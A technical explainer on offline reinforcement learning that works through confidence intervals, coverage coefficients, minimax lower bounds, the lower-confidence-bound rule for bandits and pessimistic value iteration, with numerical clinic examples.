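# Minimax optimality of confidence-bound pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

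## Learning a decision from data that cannot be added to

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect as much reward as possible, usually over many steps. In its ordinary, online form, the learner tries actions and sees what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset of past states, actions and rewards, and must use it to produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Confidence-bound pessimism is one way to do this. It scores each option by its estimated value minus a penalty that is larger where fewer records support the estimate. Theorists have proved that for some classes of problem no other method has a much better worst case, which is roughly what "minimax optimal" means.

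Collecting more data is often impractical or unsafe when people are part of the environment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and a learner that experiments on real ones can harm them early on, when it has the least data. Learning from logs of ordinary operation, such as a hospital's treatment records, avoids that risk because it requires no new experiments. But the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the logged actions, was not designed for later learning, so the logs may contain thousands of examples of some actions and hardly any of others.

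### One decision, several actions

Suppose a clinic has to pick one of A treatments to use for everyone. It has N records, each with the treatment given and a reward between 0 and 1 that scores the outcome. Let N(a) be the number of records of treatment a, r(a) its true mean reward, and r̂(a) its sample mean reward. How far can r̂(a) be from r(a)?

The standard answer is Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of the original paper, bounded the chance that a sum of independent random quantities strays above its mean, using only the endpoints of their ranges. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the two-sided form. For n independent quantities, each lying in a range of length 1, with sum S,

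P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t²/n).

Dividing the sum by n turns this into a statement about a sample mean. Put t = nε and n = N(a):

P(|r̂(a) − r(a)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2 N(a) ε²).

Now set the right-hand side equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean lies within

√( log(2/δ) / (2N(a)) )

of the sample mean (logarithms here are natural). At δ = 0.05 this half-width is 0.136 for 100 records and 0.068 for 400, so four times the data halves it. For 4 records it is 0.68, which says very little about a quantity that has to lie between 0 and 1 anyway. The dependence on δ is much weaker: with 100 records, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.005 widens the interval only from 0.136 to 0.173.

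The inequality treats n as fixed, but N(a) is random. This is not a problem if the behaviour policy's choices do not depend on earlier rewards, because we can then hold the recorded actions fixed and treat the rewards as independent draws. Logs from a system that adapts to earlier rewards require other inequalities. The interval is also often wider than necessary. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it ignores the variance of the rewards, and that Bernstein's inequality gives a much tighter interval when the variance is small compared with the range.

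One interval is not enough to choose between treatments. If a clinic has twenty of them, and each interval independently misses the truth 5% of the time, then at least one misses in 64% of datasets. The usual repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Give each of the A intervals a failure probability of δ/A and the chance of any miss is at most δ, whether or not the misses are independent. The price is an A inside the logarithm:

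|r̂(a) − r(a)| ≤ √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) ) for every action a at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The intervals widen slowly as they are made to hold for more actions at once. With 100 records per action and δ = 0.05, the half-width goes from 0.136 for a single action to 0.230 for a thousand. When there is a single decision to make, the pessimistic rule ranks actions by the lower end of their intervals, called the lower confidence bound (LCB).

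The probability δ refers to the random drawing of the dataset. If the clinic could repeat its whole record-keeping many times, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions would produce an interval that does not contain the true value. δ is not the probability that a particular treatment is bad given the records in hand, which would require a prior. The analyst chooses δ, and nothing so far determines which value to choose.

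### Many decisions in sequence

Most uses of reinforcement learning involve more than one decision and are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the process is in some state s. The learner takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called Markov because these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

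The value function of a policy π gives the total reward to expect from each starting state:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s and following π.

The discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1) makes later rewards count less. No value can then exceed the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. A second version of the model has no discount, and each episode ends after H decisions. In both versions, Q^π(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π.

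What makes these problems tractable is that a state's value follows from the values of the states that come next. The calculation is the Bellman backup:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where the sum runs over next states and V(s′) is the largest Q(s′,a′) over actions a′.

In an example with discount factor γ = 0.9, a patient's next state is either "recovered", with value 5, or "relapsed", with value 1. A slow treatment gives an immediate reward of 0.2 and leads to recovery with probability 0.7. A quick treatment gives an immediate reward of 1 and always leads to relapse.

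Q(s, slow) = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1) = 3.62

Q(s, quick) = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.90

The slow treatment is better, so V(s) = 3.62, and the backups for states that lead to s use that value. In an episode of H steps, the calculation starts at the end, where no reward remains, and works backwards. With discounting, it can start from any guess and repeat the backup. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to those of the best policy.

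All of this supposes that P is known. Offline, the learner has to estimate it from N(s,a), the number of times each state and action occur together in the data. If there are ten records of the slow treatment and nine happen to end in recovery, the backup returns 4.34 in place of 3.62, and the excess passes on to every earlier state. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error too. For a fixed function V with values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the average of V over estimated next states differs from its true average by at most

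(1/(1 − γ)) × √( log(2/δ) / (2N(s,a)) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The word "fixed" matters, because in practice V comes out of earlier backups on the same records and so depends on the same noise. A good part of the labour in the proofs goes into that dependence. Chen and colleagues also take the rewards in an MDP as known exactly, and leave only the transitions to be estimated.

### How well the data cover a policy

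Interval widths depend on counts, so a theorem about offline learning needs some way of saying where the counts are. Let d^π(s,a) be the visit frequency of policy π, the share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s. In the discounted case this is (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over steps t, where the factor in front makes the shares add up to 1. Let μ(s,a) be the corresponding frequency in the distribution that generated the data. The single-policy concentrability coefficient compares the two for the best policy, whose visit frequencies are d*:

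C* = the largest value of d*(s,a)/μ(s,a) over all states and actions, counting 0/0 as 0.

C* is at least 1 because both sets of frequencies add up to 1. With a single decision, the best policy always takes the best action a*, so C* = 1/μ(a*) and about N/C* of the N records are of that action. If a quarter of the records are of the best action, C* = 4.

The table shows a clinic with 400 records and four treatments. The intervals use the union bound at δ = 0.05, and the shares in the data are assumed to match the underlying probabilities.

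| Treatment | Records | Half-width of interval | C* if this treatment is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.40 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 100 |

The last column shows that C* depends on which treatment is best. The clinic is still trying to find that out, so it cannot calculate C* from the dataset. C* is useful for stating theorems, but a method that required its value in advance would be of limited use.

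With several states, the coefficient C* is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Suppose the best policy spends 80% of its time on one pair and 20% on another, and these pairs make up 40% and 2% of the data. The ratios are 2 and 10, so C* = 10, even though the data cover most of the policy's path fairly well.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built their theory around this coefficient because it spans two kinds of dataset that earlier work had treated separately. When C* = 1, the data have exactly the best policy's visit frequencies, so they are expert data and copying the recorded actions is enough. As C* grows, more of the dataset consists of things the best policy would never do. When C* is infinite, the best policy goes somewhere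 the data don't cover. Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

Much of the earlier theory assumed a stronger condition, all-policy coverage, which requires the same ratio to be bounded for every policy. The relevant coefficient is then the largest over all policies. In the clinic it is 100, whichever treatment is best, because the policies include one that always prescribes treatment 4. If the clinic had never tried treatment 4, the all-policy coefficient would be infinite, but C* would still be 4 if treatment 2 were best. Data like these, which cover one good policy but not every policy, give partial coverage.

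Both coefficients count visits to state-action pairs and ignore the order of events, which can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Jiang and Xie give the example of an MDP with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action over 20 steps, a method that reweights whole episodes needs an enormous dataset, because only about one recorded episode in a million takes that action every time. But half of all the recorded steps take the first action, so the coverage coefficient is just 2.

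### Worst cases and guarantees

A rule for choosing from data can look good or bad depending on the problem. A rule that always prescribes treatment 1 is unbeatable where treatment 1 is best. To compare rules without assuming that kind of luck, statisticians use minimax risk. The loss here is suboptimality, the value of the best option minus the value of the one chosen. For a given rule and a given problem, average the suboptimality over the datasets that the problem might produce. Then take the problem in some stated class where this average is largest. The minimax risk is the smallest worst case that any rule can achieve:

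minimax risk = inf over rules, sup over problems in the class, of E[ r(a*) − r(â) ],

where â is the action that the rule picks. A rule is minimax optimal over the class if its own worst case matches this number, in practice up to a constant factor and usually logarithms.

The same decision problem can have very different optimal rates, depending on what the learner can assume about the data in the chosen class of problems. Suppose the class contains every single-decision problem with rewards between 0 and 1, whatever the coverage. It then includes problems where the best action never appears in the data, so no rule can do well on all of them, and the minimax risk stays away from zero however large N is. Every rule is about equally bad by this standard, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore fix a number C* and admit only problems with 1/μ(a*) ≤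 C*. When C* is 2 or more, they prove that no rule can have a worst-case expected suboptimality below the order of √(C*/N), or below a constant if N is smaller than C*. When C* is strictly between 1 and 2, the best possible rate falls exponentially in N, because the best action then makes up more than half of the data on average and the learner can find it by counting records, without using the rewards.

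Minimax risk is an average over datasets, but many theorems on offline learning instead state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality is at most ε. These two criteria can rank rules differently. For example, a rule that always loses 0.01 has the same expected suboptimality as one that loses nothing on 99% of datasets and 1 on the rest. At δ = 0.05, the second rule has the better guarantee, a loss of zero. At δ = 0.005, it can only guarantee a loss of at most 1, which is far worse than the first rule's 0.01. The difference may matter to a hospital that will only ever have one dataset.

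*High-probability minimax lower bounds* (Ma, Verchand and Samworth, 2024) gives the less artificial example of estimating a mean from n observations when the variance is known only to be at most σ². The sample mean is exactly minimax for expected squared error, with a worst-case value of σ²/n. But for some distributions, its squared error exceeds about 368σ²/n with probability at least δ = 0.001. Another estimator, which splits the data into groups and takes the median of the group means, keeps the squared error below a constant times 6.9σ²/n with probability 1 − δ. The usual minimax criterion misses this advantage because it considers only expected error. The sample mean does better when rewards lie between 0 and 1, since Hoeffding's inequality then gives an error bound that depends only logarithmically on δ.

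A high-probability bound on suboptimality converts easily into a bound on its expectation, but the reverse conversion gives a weaker result. If suboptimality is at most ε with probability 1 − δ and can never exceed 1, its expectation is at most ε + δ. Rashidinejad and colleagues set δ = 1/N, so the datasets on which the bound fails add only about 1/N to the expectation. In the other direction, an expected suboptimality of ε guarantees only that suboptimality stays below ε/δ with probability 1 − δ. When ε = δ = 0.01, this bound equals 1, the maximum possible suboptimality, so it provides no information.

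## The lower-confidence-bound rule with a single decision

The clinic's simplest option is to choose the treatment with the highest sample mean. This greedy rule works well when every treatment has plenty of records. When many treatments have only a few records each, the highest sample mean often belongs to one whose few results were good by chance. Theorists call this single-decision problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and the actions arms.

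### Why the greedy rule fails

Rashidinejad and colleagues illustrate the failure with a bandit whose best arm always gives a reward of 1/2. Every other arm gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1/4. Suppose that nearly all the records are of the best arm and that each of the others has a single record. An arm with one record has a sample mean of 0 or 1, and a sample mean of 1 exceeds the best arm's 1/2. With ten such arms, the chance that at least one has a sample mean of 1 is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%. The greedy rule then picks an arm whose true mean is 1/4 below the best arm's. Extra records of the best arm would not help, since its sample mean already equals its true mean.

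If the arms and their shares of the data stay the same, this problem fades as N grows, because every arm collects more records. The greedy rule keeps failing only if the poor arms' shares shrink as N grows, so that each still has only a few records. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any ε below 0.3 and any N of at least 500, there is a bandit with 1/μ(a*) at most 1.1 on which the greedy rule has an expected suboptimality of at least ε. The rule's error can therefore fail to shrink as N grows even when more than 90% of the data comes from the best arm.

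The proof changes the rewards slightly and uses N³ arms. The best arm always gives a reward of 2ε, and each of the others gives 2.1ε or nothing with equal probability. With so many arms, the dataset almost never contains the same poor arm twice. About one record in eleven is of some poor arm, and each such record has an even chance of showing a reward of 2.1ε, just above the best arm's. The greedy rule therefore picks a poor arm with probability at least 0.98, and each mistake lowers the expected reward by 0.95ε. Rescaling ε then gives the stated result.

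At N = 500 the construction has 125 million arms, far more than any clinic has. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a smaller example with 1,000 arms. One arm has mean 0.99 and 10,000 records, and the other 999 have mean 0.01 and one record each. The chance that at least one of the 999 shows a reward of 1 is above 99.99%, and when this happens the greedy rule loses 0.98. They argue that a problem with many arms is a fair model of one with many states, where choosing a policy is like choosing an arm. Thirty states with two actions each allow about a billion policies. The analogy is loose because policies that agree in most states share most of their data, so their errors, unlike those of separate arms, are not independent. But it explains why a learner with few actions per state can still have very many options to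 overestimate.

### The rule and its guarantee

For an arm with at least one record, Rashidinejad and colleagues set the penalty of the LCB rule to the half-width that holds for all arms at once:

b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where |A| is the number of arms. An arm with no records gets r̂(a) = 0 and b(a) = 1. The rule picks the arm with the largest r̂(a) − b(a).

Take two arms and δ = 0.05. The first has 1,000 records with a mean of 0.60, and the second has 4 records with a mean of 0.75.

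| Arm | Records | Sample mean | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.553 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.740 | 0.010 |

The greedy rule picks the second arm and the LCB rule picks the first. Three successes in four trials are weak evidence, because an arm that succeeds half the time does at least that well in 31% of such samples. If the second arm's observed mean stayed at 0.75, it would need 57 records for the LCB rule to pick it.

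The guarantee has a three-line proof. Suppose that every interval contains its true mean, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Let â be the arm that the rule picks, and let a be any arm at all. Then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â), because the interval for â contains r(â),

r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a), because â has the highest lower bound,

r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a), because the interval for a contains r(a).

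Write Δ(a) = r(a*) − r(a) for the gap between arm a and the best arm. Chaining the three lines gives r(a*) − r(â) ≤ Δ(a) + 2b(a). This holds for every a, so

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ min over a of [ Δ(a) + 2b(a) ].

The bound does not depend on the chosen arm's penalty. If the first arm in the table is the best, the rule loses at most 2 × 0.047 = 0.094, however few records the second has. The minimum also keeps the bound small when the best arm has few records but a well-recorded arm is nearly as good. If the true means are 0.60 and 0.62, the bound is 0.02 + 0.094 = 0.114. The rule can still lose a large amount. If the second arm's true mean is 0.90, choosing the first loses 0.30, which the inequality permits because the first arm's gap is also 0.30.

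The same steps for the greedy rule give Δ(a) + b(a) + b(â), where b(â) is the penalty of the arm the rule picks, which may have only one record. In the two-arm example, the bound rises from 0.094 to 0.787. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds of both kinds for expected regret. Its LCB bound is the minimum above plus δ, which covers the datasets on which some interval fails. Its greedy bound also contains the widest interval among all arms worse than the comparison arm.

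Buckman and colleagues prove a more general inequality, for a learner that maximizes any stand-in for the true objective:

regret ≤ min over options of [ gap + underestimate ] + max over options of [ overestimate ].

One badly overestimated option is enough to make the last term large, but underestimates do serious harm only if they affect every good option. When its intervals hold, a lower confidence bound doesn't overestimate any option, so the last term is at most zero, and it underestimates each option a by at most 2b(a). Subtracting a large constant from every score would also prevent overestimates, but it would increase every underestimate by that constant. It would also leave the ranking unchanged, since a penalty can change the decision only if it differs between options.

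Buckman and colleagues cite earlier forms of pessimism in work on logged bandit data, safe reinforcement learning and planning with uncertain transition probabilities. The inequality for lower bounds is close to folklore, since it uses little beyond the definition of a confidence interval. It also applies when the options are whole policies. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) uses it to drop a common requirement of greedy methods, that the behaviour policy try every action often enough in every state. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends it to measures of risk that depend on the whole distribution of rewards. In both papers, as in the survey by Jiang and Xie, the bound on the learner's loss depends only on how much it underestimates the best policy's value.

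### The worst case within a box

The confidence intervals together define a box of plausible means:

B = { r : |r(a) − r̂(a)| ≤ b(a) for every arm a }.

Imagine that the clinic picks an arm and an adversary then picks the point in the box that makes this arm look worst. The lowest mean available for arm a is r̂(a) − b(a). The LCB rule therefore solves

max over arms a of min over r in B of r(a),

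which makes it a maximin rule: it maximizes the minimum. Each mean in a box can take its lowest value regardless of the others, so the lower corner is the worst point for every arm at once. Buckman and colleagues describe the rule as acting as though this worst possible world were the real one. A confidence set of another shape gives a different pessimistic rule. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) studies a whole family of them and finds that a generalization of the LCB rule is, in a certain sense, optimal.

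The maximin rule protects against a low reward, not against a large regret. Suppose the second arm had 100 records with a mean of 0.65. The two intervals would be 0.553 to 0.647 and 0.502 to 0.798. The LCB rule still picks the first arm, since 0.553 is the higher lower bound. But the regret from that choice could be as large as 0.798 − 0.553 = 0.245, whereas the regret from choosing the second arm could be at most 0.647 − 0.502 = 0.145. A clinic that wanted to limit its largest regret over the box would therefore pick the second arm, as the greedy rule does. With two arms and symmetric intervals, these two rules always agree, because both worst-case regrets include the sum of the two penalties, which cancels when they are compared. The maximin property is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect low regret. The reasons to expect it are the inequality above and how often the data contain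 the best arm.

### The rate and a matching lower bound

The inequality becomes a rate once C* limits the size of b(a*). The best arm's count N(a*) is random, with a mean of at least N/C*. A standard tail bound for counts, the Chernoff bound, shows that N(a*) falls below half its mean with probability at most exp(−Nμ(a*)/8). This is at most δ if N ≥ 8C* log(1/δ). Otherwise N(a*) is at least N/(2C*), and putting that into the formula for the penalty gives

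r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2 √( C* log(2|A|/δ) / N ), with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The 2δ covers the two things that can go wrong, a false interval or an unusually low count. Setting δ = 1/N turns this into a bound on expected suboptimality of order

√( C* log(2N|A|) / N ).

In the earlier clinic with 400 records and four treatments, suppose treatment 2 is best, so that C* = 4. At δ = 0.05 the formula gives 0.45. The clinic's 100 records of that treatment give a tighter bound, 2b(a*) = 0.32, because the formula allows for a count as low as 50. The clinic can apply the rule without knowing C*, which appears only in the analysis. The same argument works with any well-recorded treatment in place of the best one, so if the best treatment is missing from the records, the rule still does nearly as well as the best treatment they cover.

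The rule works on the construction where the greedy rule fails because its bound depends on the number of arms only through a logarithm. With N³ arms, log(2N|A|) is about 4 log N, so the bound still goes to zero as N grows. At N = 500 and δ = 1/N, the general bound is a weak 0.47, but on that construction the rule picks the best arm almost every time, because an arm with one record gets a penalty of about 3.6, which outweighs any reward between 0 and 1.

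Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the matching lower bound of order √(C*/N), for C* of at least 2, using Le Cam's method, which compares two problems that need different decisions but produce nearly the same data. In both problems, a common arm supplies a share 1 − 1/C* of the data and a rare arm supplies the remaining 1/C*. The common arm has mean 1/2 in both problems, while the rare arm has mean 1/2 − g in one and 1/2 + g in the other. Whichever arm a rule picks, it loses g in one of the two problems.

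Only the rare arm's records, which number about N/C*, help distinguish the two problems. Distinguishing a coin with bias −g from one with bias +g takes on the order of 1/g² tosses. If g is a small multiple of √(C*/N), there are too few records, and every rule has a substantial chance of choosing wrongly in at least one problem. Its worst-case expected loss is then of order g, which is √(C*/N) up to a constant. The condition C* ≥ 2 ensures that the common arm's share is also at least 1/C*, so both problems belong to the class whichever arm is best. When C* < 2, a rule that counts records can do better, and no single penalty width is optimal both in this range and for C* ≥ 2.

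The upper and lower bounds have the same rate but very different constants. With the best choice of g, Le Cam's argument gives a lower bound of about 0.023 √(C*/N). For two arms and N = 10,000, the LCB guarantee is about 6.5 √(C*/N), some 280 times larger. If C* = 4, the best achievable worst-case loss is therefore between 0.0005 and 0.13. The LCB rule is minimax optimal in how its loss scales with N and C*, but another rule might still have a loss several times smaller.

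The result also depends on the class of problems. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) contrasts this analysis, which fixes C*, with that of Xiao and colleagues, who fix each arm's count and find that greedy and optimistic rules are also minimax optimal. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the class with bounded C* for a version of the problem that penalizes the learner for departing from a reference policy.

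### When the best choice depends on the patient

A clinic usually knows something about a patient before choosing a treatment. In a contextual bandit, each patient arrives in one of S states, with probability ρ(s) for state s. The choice of treatment affects only that patient's reward. A policy assigns an arm to each state. The coverage coefficient becomes the largest value of ρ(s)/μ(s,π*(s)) over all states, where π* is the best policy and μ(s,a) is the share of the data with state s and arm a. In each state s, the LCB rule chooses the arm a with the largest r̂(s,a) − b(s,a).

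A first bound follows from the bandit inequality, which limits the loss in state s to at most 2b(s,π*(s)). The best arm in state s has at least about Nρ(s)/C* records, so the state contributes at most ρ(s) × √(C*/(Nρ(s))) = √(ρ(s)C*/N) to the average loss, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total over S states is at most √(SC*/N). States where the best arm never appears add a term of order S/N.

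For expert data, where C* = 1, this bound is too pessimistic, because simply copying the records gives a loss of order S/N, far below √(S/N). Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule does equally well there, and that for S ≥ 2 and every C* ≥ 1 its expected suboptimality is at most of order

√( S(C* − 1)/N ) + S/N, up to logarithms.

The improvement from C* to C* − 1 comes from dividing the states into two groups. In some states, the best arm is expected to have at least ten times as many records as all the others combined. The other arms' penalties are then so much larger that the rule almost always picks the best arm, even if the rewards are nearly equal, and so in effect copies the majority. The first bound applies in the remaining states. The best arms account for at least 1/C* of all records, which leaves at most 1 − 1/C* for the others. The remaining states therefore have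 a total probability of at most 10(C* − 1), which is small when C* is near 1.

The S/N term comes from rare states. A state with probability 1/N has about a 37% chance of never appearing in N records, even if the data are perfect. A wrong guess in such a state lowers the average reward by up to 1/N, and there can be nearly S such states. With only one state, the chance of never seeing the best arm falls exponentially with N.

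The table shows the combined rate for S = 10, without constants or logarithms.

| C* | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 |
| 1.001 | 0.0020 | 0.00011 |
| 1.1 | 0.011 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.0095 |

A hundred times as much data reduces the loss a hundredfold for pure expert data and about tenfold when C* = 2, and the learner does not need to know which case applies. The rate changes from 1/N to 1/√N around C* = 1 + S/N, so at N = 1,000,000 the slower rate mostly applies even when C* = 1.001.

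Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no rule can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic and constant factors. For C* of at least 2, they place a separate two-arm problem in each state, with the rare arm slightly better or slightly worse than the common one. Each state has only about N/(SC*) records of its rare arm, so the data cannot resolve gaps of up to about √(SC*/N). When C* is between 1 and 2, they put these hard problems in states with a total probability of C* − 1 and assign the remaining probability to a state with only one action. For C* = 1, they adapt an existing lower bound for imitation learning.

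Copying the most frequent action does not achieve this rate, although it works very well in a bandit with C* below 2. With more than one state, the same C* allows the bad records to be concentrated in one of them. If C* = 1.5, half of all patients can be in a state where the wrong treatment is slightly more common in the records than the right one. Copying then picks the wrong treatment for all of them and loses about 0.5 per patient on average, however large N becomes. The LCB rule uses the rewards, so it finds the better treatment once both have enough records.

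The penalty in the contextual theorem is much wider than Hoeffding's inequality requires:

b(s,a) = √( 2000 log(2S|A|/δ) / N(s,a) ).

The 2000 replaces a factor of 1/2, which makes the penalty about 63 times wider. With 10 states, two arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty exceeds 1, the whole range of the reward, until a state-arm pair has about 13,400 records. At smaller counts the rule mostly ranks arms by how often they appear. The large constant makes it easy to prove that the rule picks the best arm wherever that arm dominates the data, with a failure probability of about N^−10 for each comparison. The theorem establishes the rate, but a clinic with a few thousand records would have little reason to use its penalty.

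## Pessimistic value iteration with many decisions in sequence

In a sequence of decisions, backups pass any overestimate on to earlier states. To deal with this, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) presents a method called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which subtracts a penalty at every backup.

The dataset consists of K episodes of H steps each, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let N_h(s,a) be the number of episodes that have state s and action a at step h. For any function V of the next state, write the true backup at step h as

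T_h V(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ P_h(s′|s,a) V(s′).

PEVI starts at the end of the episode, where V̂_{H+1} = 0, and does the following for h = H, then H − 1, and so on down to 1:

1. Estimate the backup T_h V̂_{h+1}(s,a) from the data, for every state and action. If there are few enough states to count, this is the average of the reward plus V̂_{h+1}(next state) over the N_h(s,a) records. Call the estimate T̂_h V̂_{h+1}(s,a).
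2. Subtract a penalty b_h(s,a).
3. Truncate the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay. This gives Q̂_h(s,a).
4. Act greedily: in each state s, the policy π̂ takes the action with the largest Q̂_h(s,a).
5. Set V̂_h(s) to that largest value and move one step back.

Online learners often add a bonus of the same form, so that they try actions with few records. PEVI flips its sign.

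In a two-step example, the first action is to go left or right and earns no reward. Each choice leads to a different state with a single action, which earns a reward and ends the episode. The dataset has 400 episodes that went left, with a mean reward of 0.6, and 4 that went right, with a mean reward of 0.9. The penalty is 1/√N_h(s,a).

| Branch | Records | Mean reward | Pessimistic value at step 2 | Pessimistic value at step 1 |
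|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 400 | 0.6 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Right | 4 | 0.9 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, truncated to 0 |

PEVI chooses left, while value iteration without a penalty compares 0.6 with 0.9 and chooses right. At step 2 the two branches are still fairly close, at 0.55 and 0.40. The second penalty widens the gap because PEVI penalizes a poorly recorded path at every step. The penalty 1/√N is only illustrative. By Hoeffding's inequality, an interval of that half-width around a single estimated mean reward can fail to contain the true mean with probability up to 2e^−2, or about 27%.

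### Three sources of loss

To see what the penalties achieve, Jin and colleagues split the suboptimality of the learned policy into three terms. Define the error of one backup as

ι_h(s,a) = T_h V̂_{h+1}(s,a) − Q̂_h(s,a).

It is positive where the algorithm underestimates the backup and negative where it overestimates. It leaves out any error in V̂_{h+1}, because both terms use the same V̂_{h+1}.

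Start with the gap between the computed value of π̂ and its true value. In any state, V̂_h equals T_h V̂_{h+1} − ι_h at the action that π̂ takes, and the true value of π̂ equals T_h applied to its own true value at the next step. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward. What remains is −ι_h plus the same gap at the next state, averaged over where the process goes. Repeating this until the end of the episode gives

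V̂_1(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) = − Σ_h E_π̂[ ι_h(s_h,a_h) ],

where E_π̂ averages over episodes that follow π̂. The same steps for the best policy π* produce an extra term, because V̂_h is the value of π̂'s action and π* may take another:

V*(s₁) − V̂_1(s₁) = Σ_h E_π*[ ι_h(s_h,a_h) ] + Σ_h E_π*[ Q̂_h(s_h,π*) − Q̂_h(s_h,π̂) ].

Adding the two lines removes V̂_1 and leaves the suboptimality:

V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) = − Σ_h E_π̂[ ι_h ] + Σ_h E_π*[ ι_h ] + Σ_h E_π*[ Q̂_h(s_h,π*) − Q̂_h(s_h,π̂) ].

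Jin and colleagues call these terms, in order, spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimization error. The optimization error is never positive when π̂ is greedy, since no action has a higher Q̂_h than the one π̂ takes. The intrinsic uncertainty is an average of errors along a path that does not depend on the data. In a bandit with unpenalized sample means, this average has expectation zero.

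Spurious correlation is harder to control because the same records determine both the errors and the policy. The greedy rule failed in the bandit for this reason. Each arm's error is zero on average, but the rule tends to pick an arm that it has overestimated.

Suppose the true mean rewards in the two-step example are 0.6 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The terms are then as follows.

| Term | Without a penalty (goes right) | PEVI (goes left) |
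|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.10 |
| Optimization error | −0.30 | 0 |
| Suboptimality | 0.10 | 0 |

Jiang and Xie give a discounted version of the decomposition, in which the sums over steps become averages over visit frequencies, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). They note that a greedy method needs data covering both the learned policy and the best one. Because no one can predict which policy the method will learn, theorems for greedy methods usually assume all-policy coverage.

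### What a valid penalty guarantees

A penalty is valid at level δ if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the dataset,

|T̂_h V̂_{h+1}(s,a) − T_h V̂_{h+1}(s,a)| ≤ b_h(s,a) for every state, action and step at once.

Jin and colleagues call such a penalty an uncertainty quantifier, and write ξ for δ. The condition applies to one backup at a time, using the V̂_{h+1} that the algorithm has computed. The penalty b_h need not cover the errors that later steps introduce into V̂_{h+1}, because those steps have their own penalties.

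Suppose the inequality holds. Then every backup error satisfies

0 ≤ ι_h(s,a) ≤ 2b_h(s,a).

The left-hand inequality follows from two cases. If the penalized estimate T̂_h V̂_{h+1} − b_h is negative, truncation sets Q̂_h to 0, so ι_h equals T_h V̂_{h+1}, which cannot be negative. Otherwise, Q̂_h is at most T̂_h V̂_{h+1} − b_h, which by validity is at most T_h V̂_{h+1}.

For the right-hand inequality, the penalized estimate T̂_h V̂_{h+1} − b_h is at most T_h V̂_{h+1}, which is at most H − h + 1. The upper truncation therefore never lowers the estimate, so Q̂_h is at least T̂_h V̂_{h+1} − b_h. Hence ι_h is at most T_h V̂_{h+1} − T̂_h V̂_{h+1} + b_h, which is at most 2b_h.

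Now return to the decomposition. Since ι_h is never negative, the spurious correlation is at most zero. The optimization error is at most zero because π̂ is greedy. Only the intrinsic uncertainty is left:

V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[ b_h(s_h,a_h) ], with probability at least 1 − δ.

The loss is at most twice the expected total penalty along the best policy's path. With H = 1, this is the bandit bound 2b(a*). In the two-step example, if the penalties bound the estimation errors and left is the better branch, the loss is at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2.

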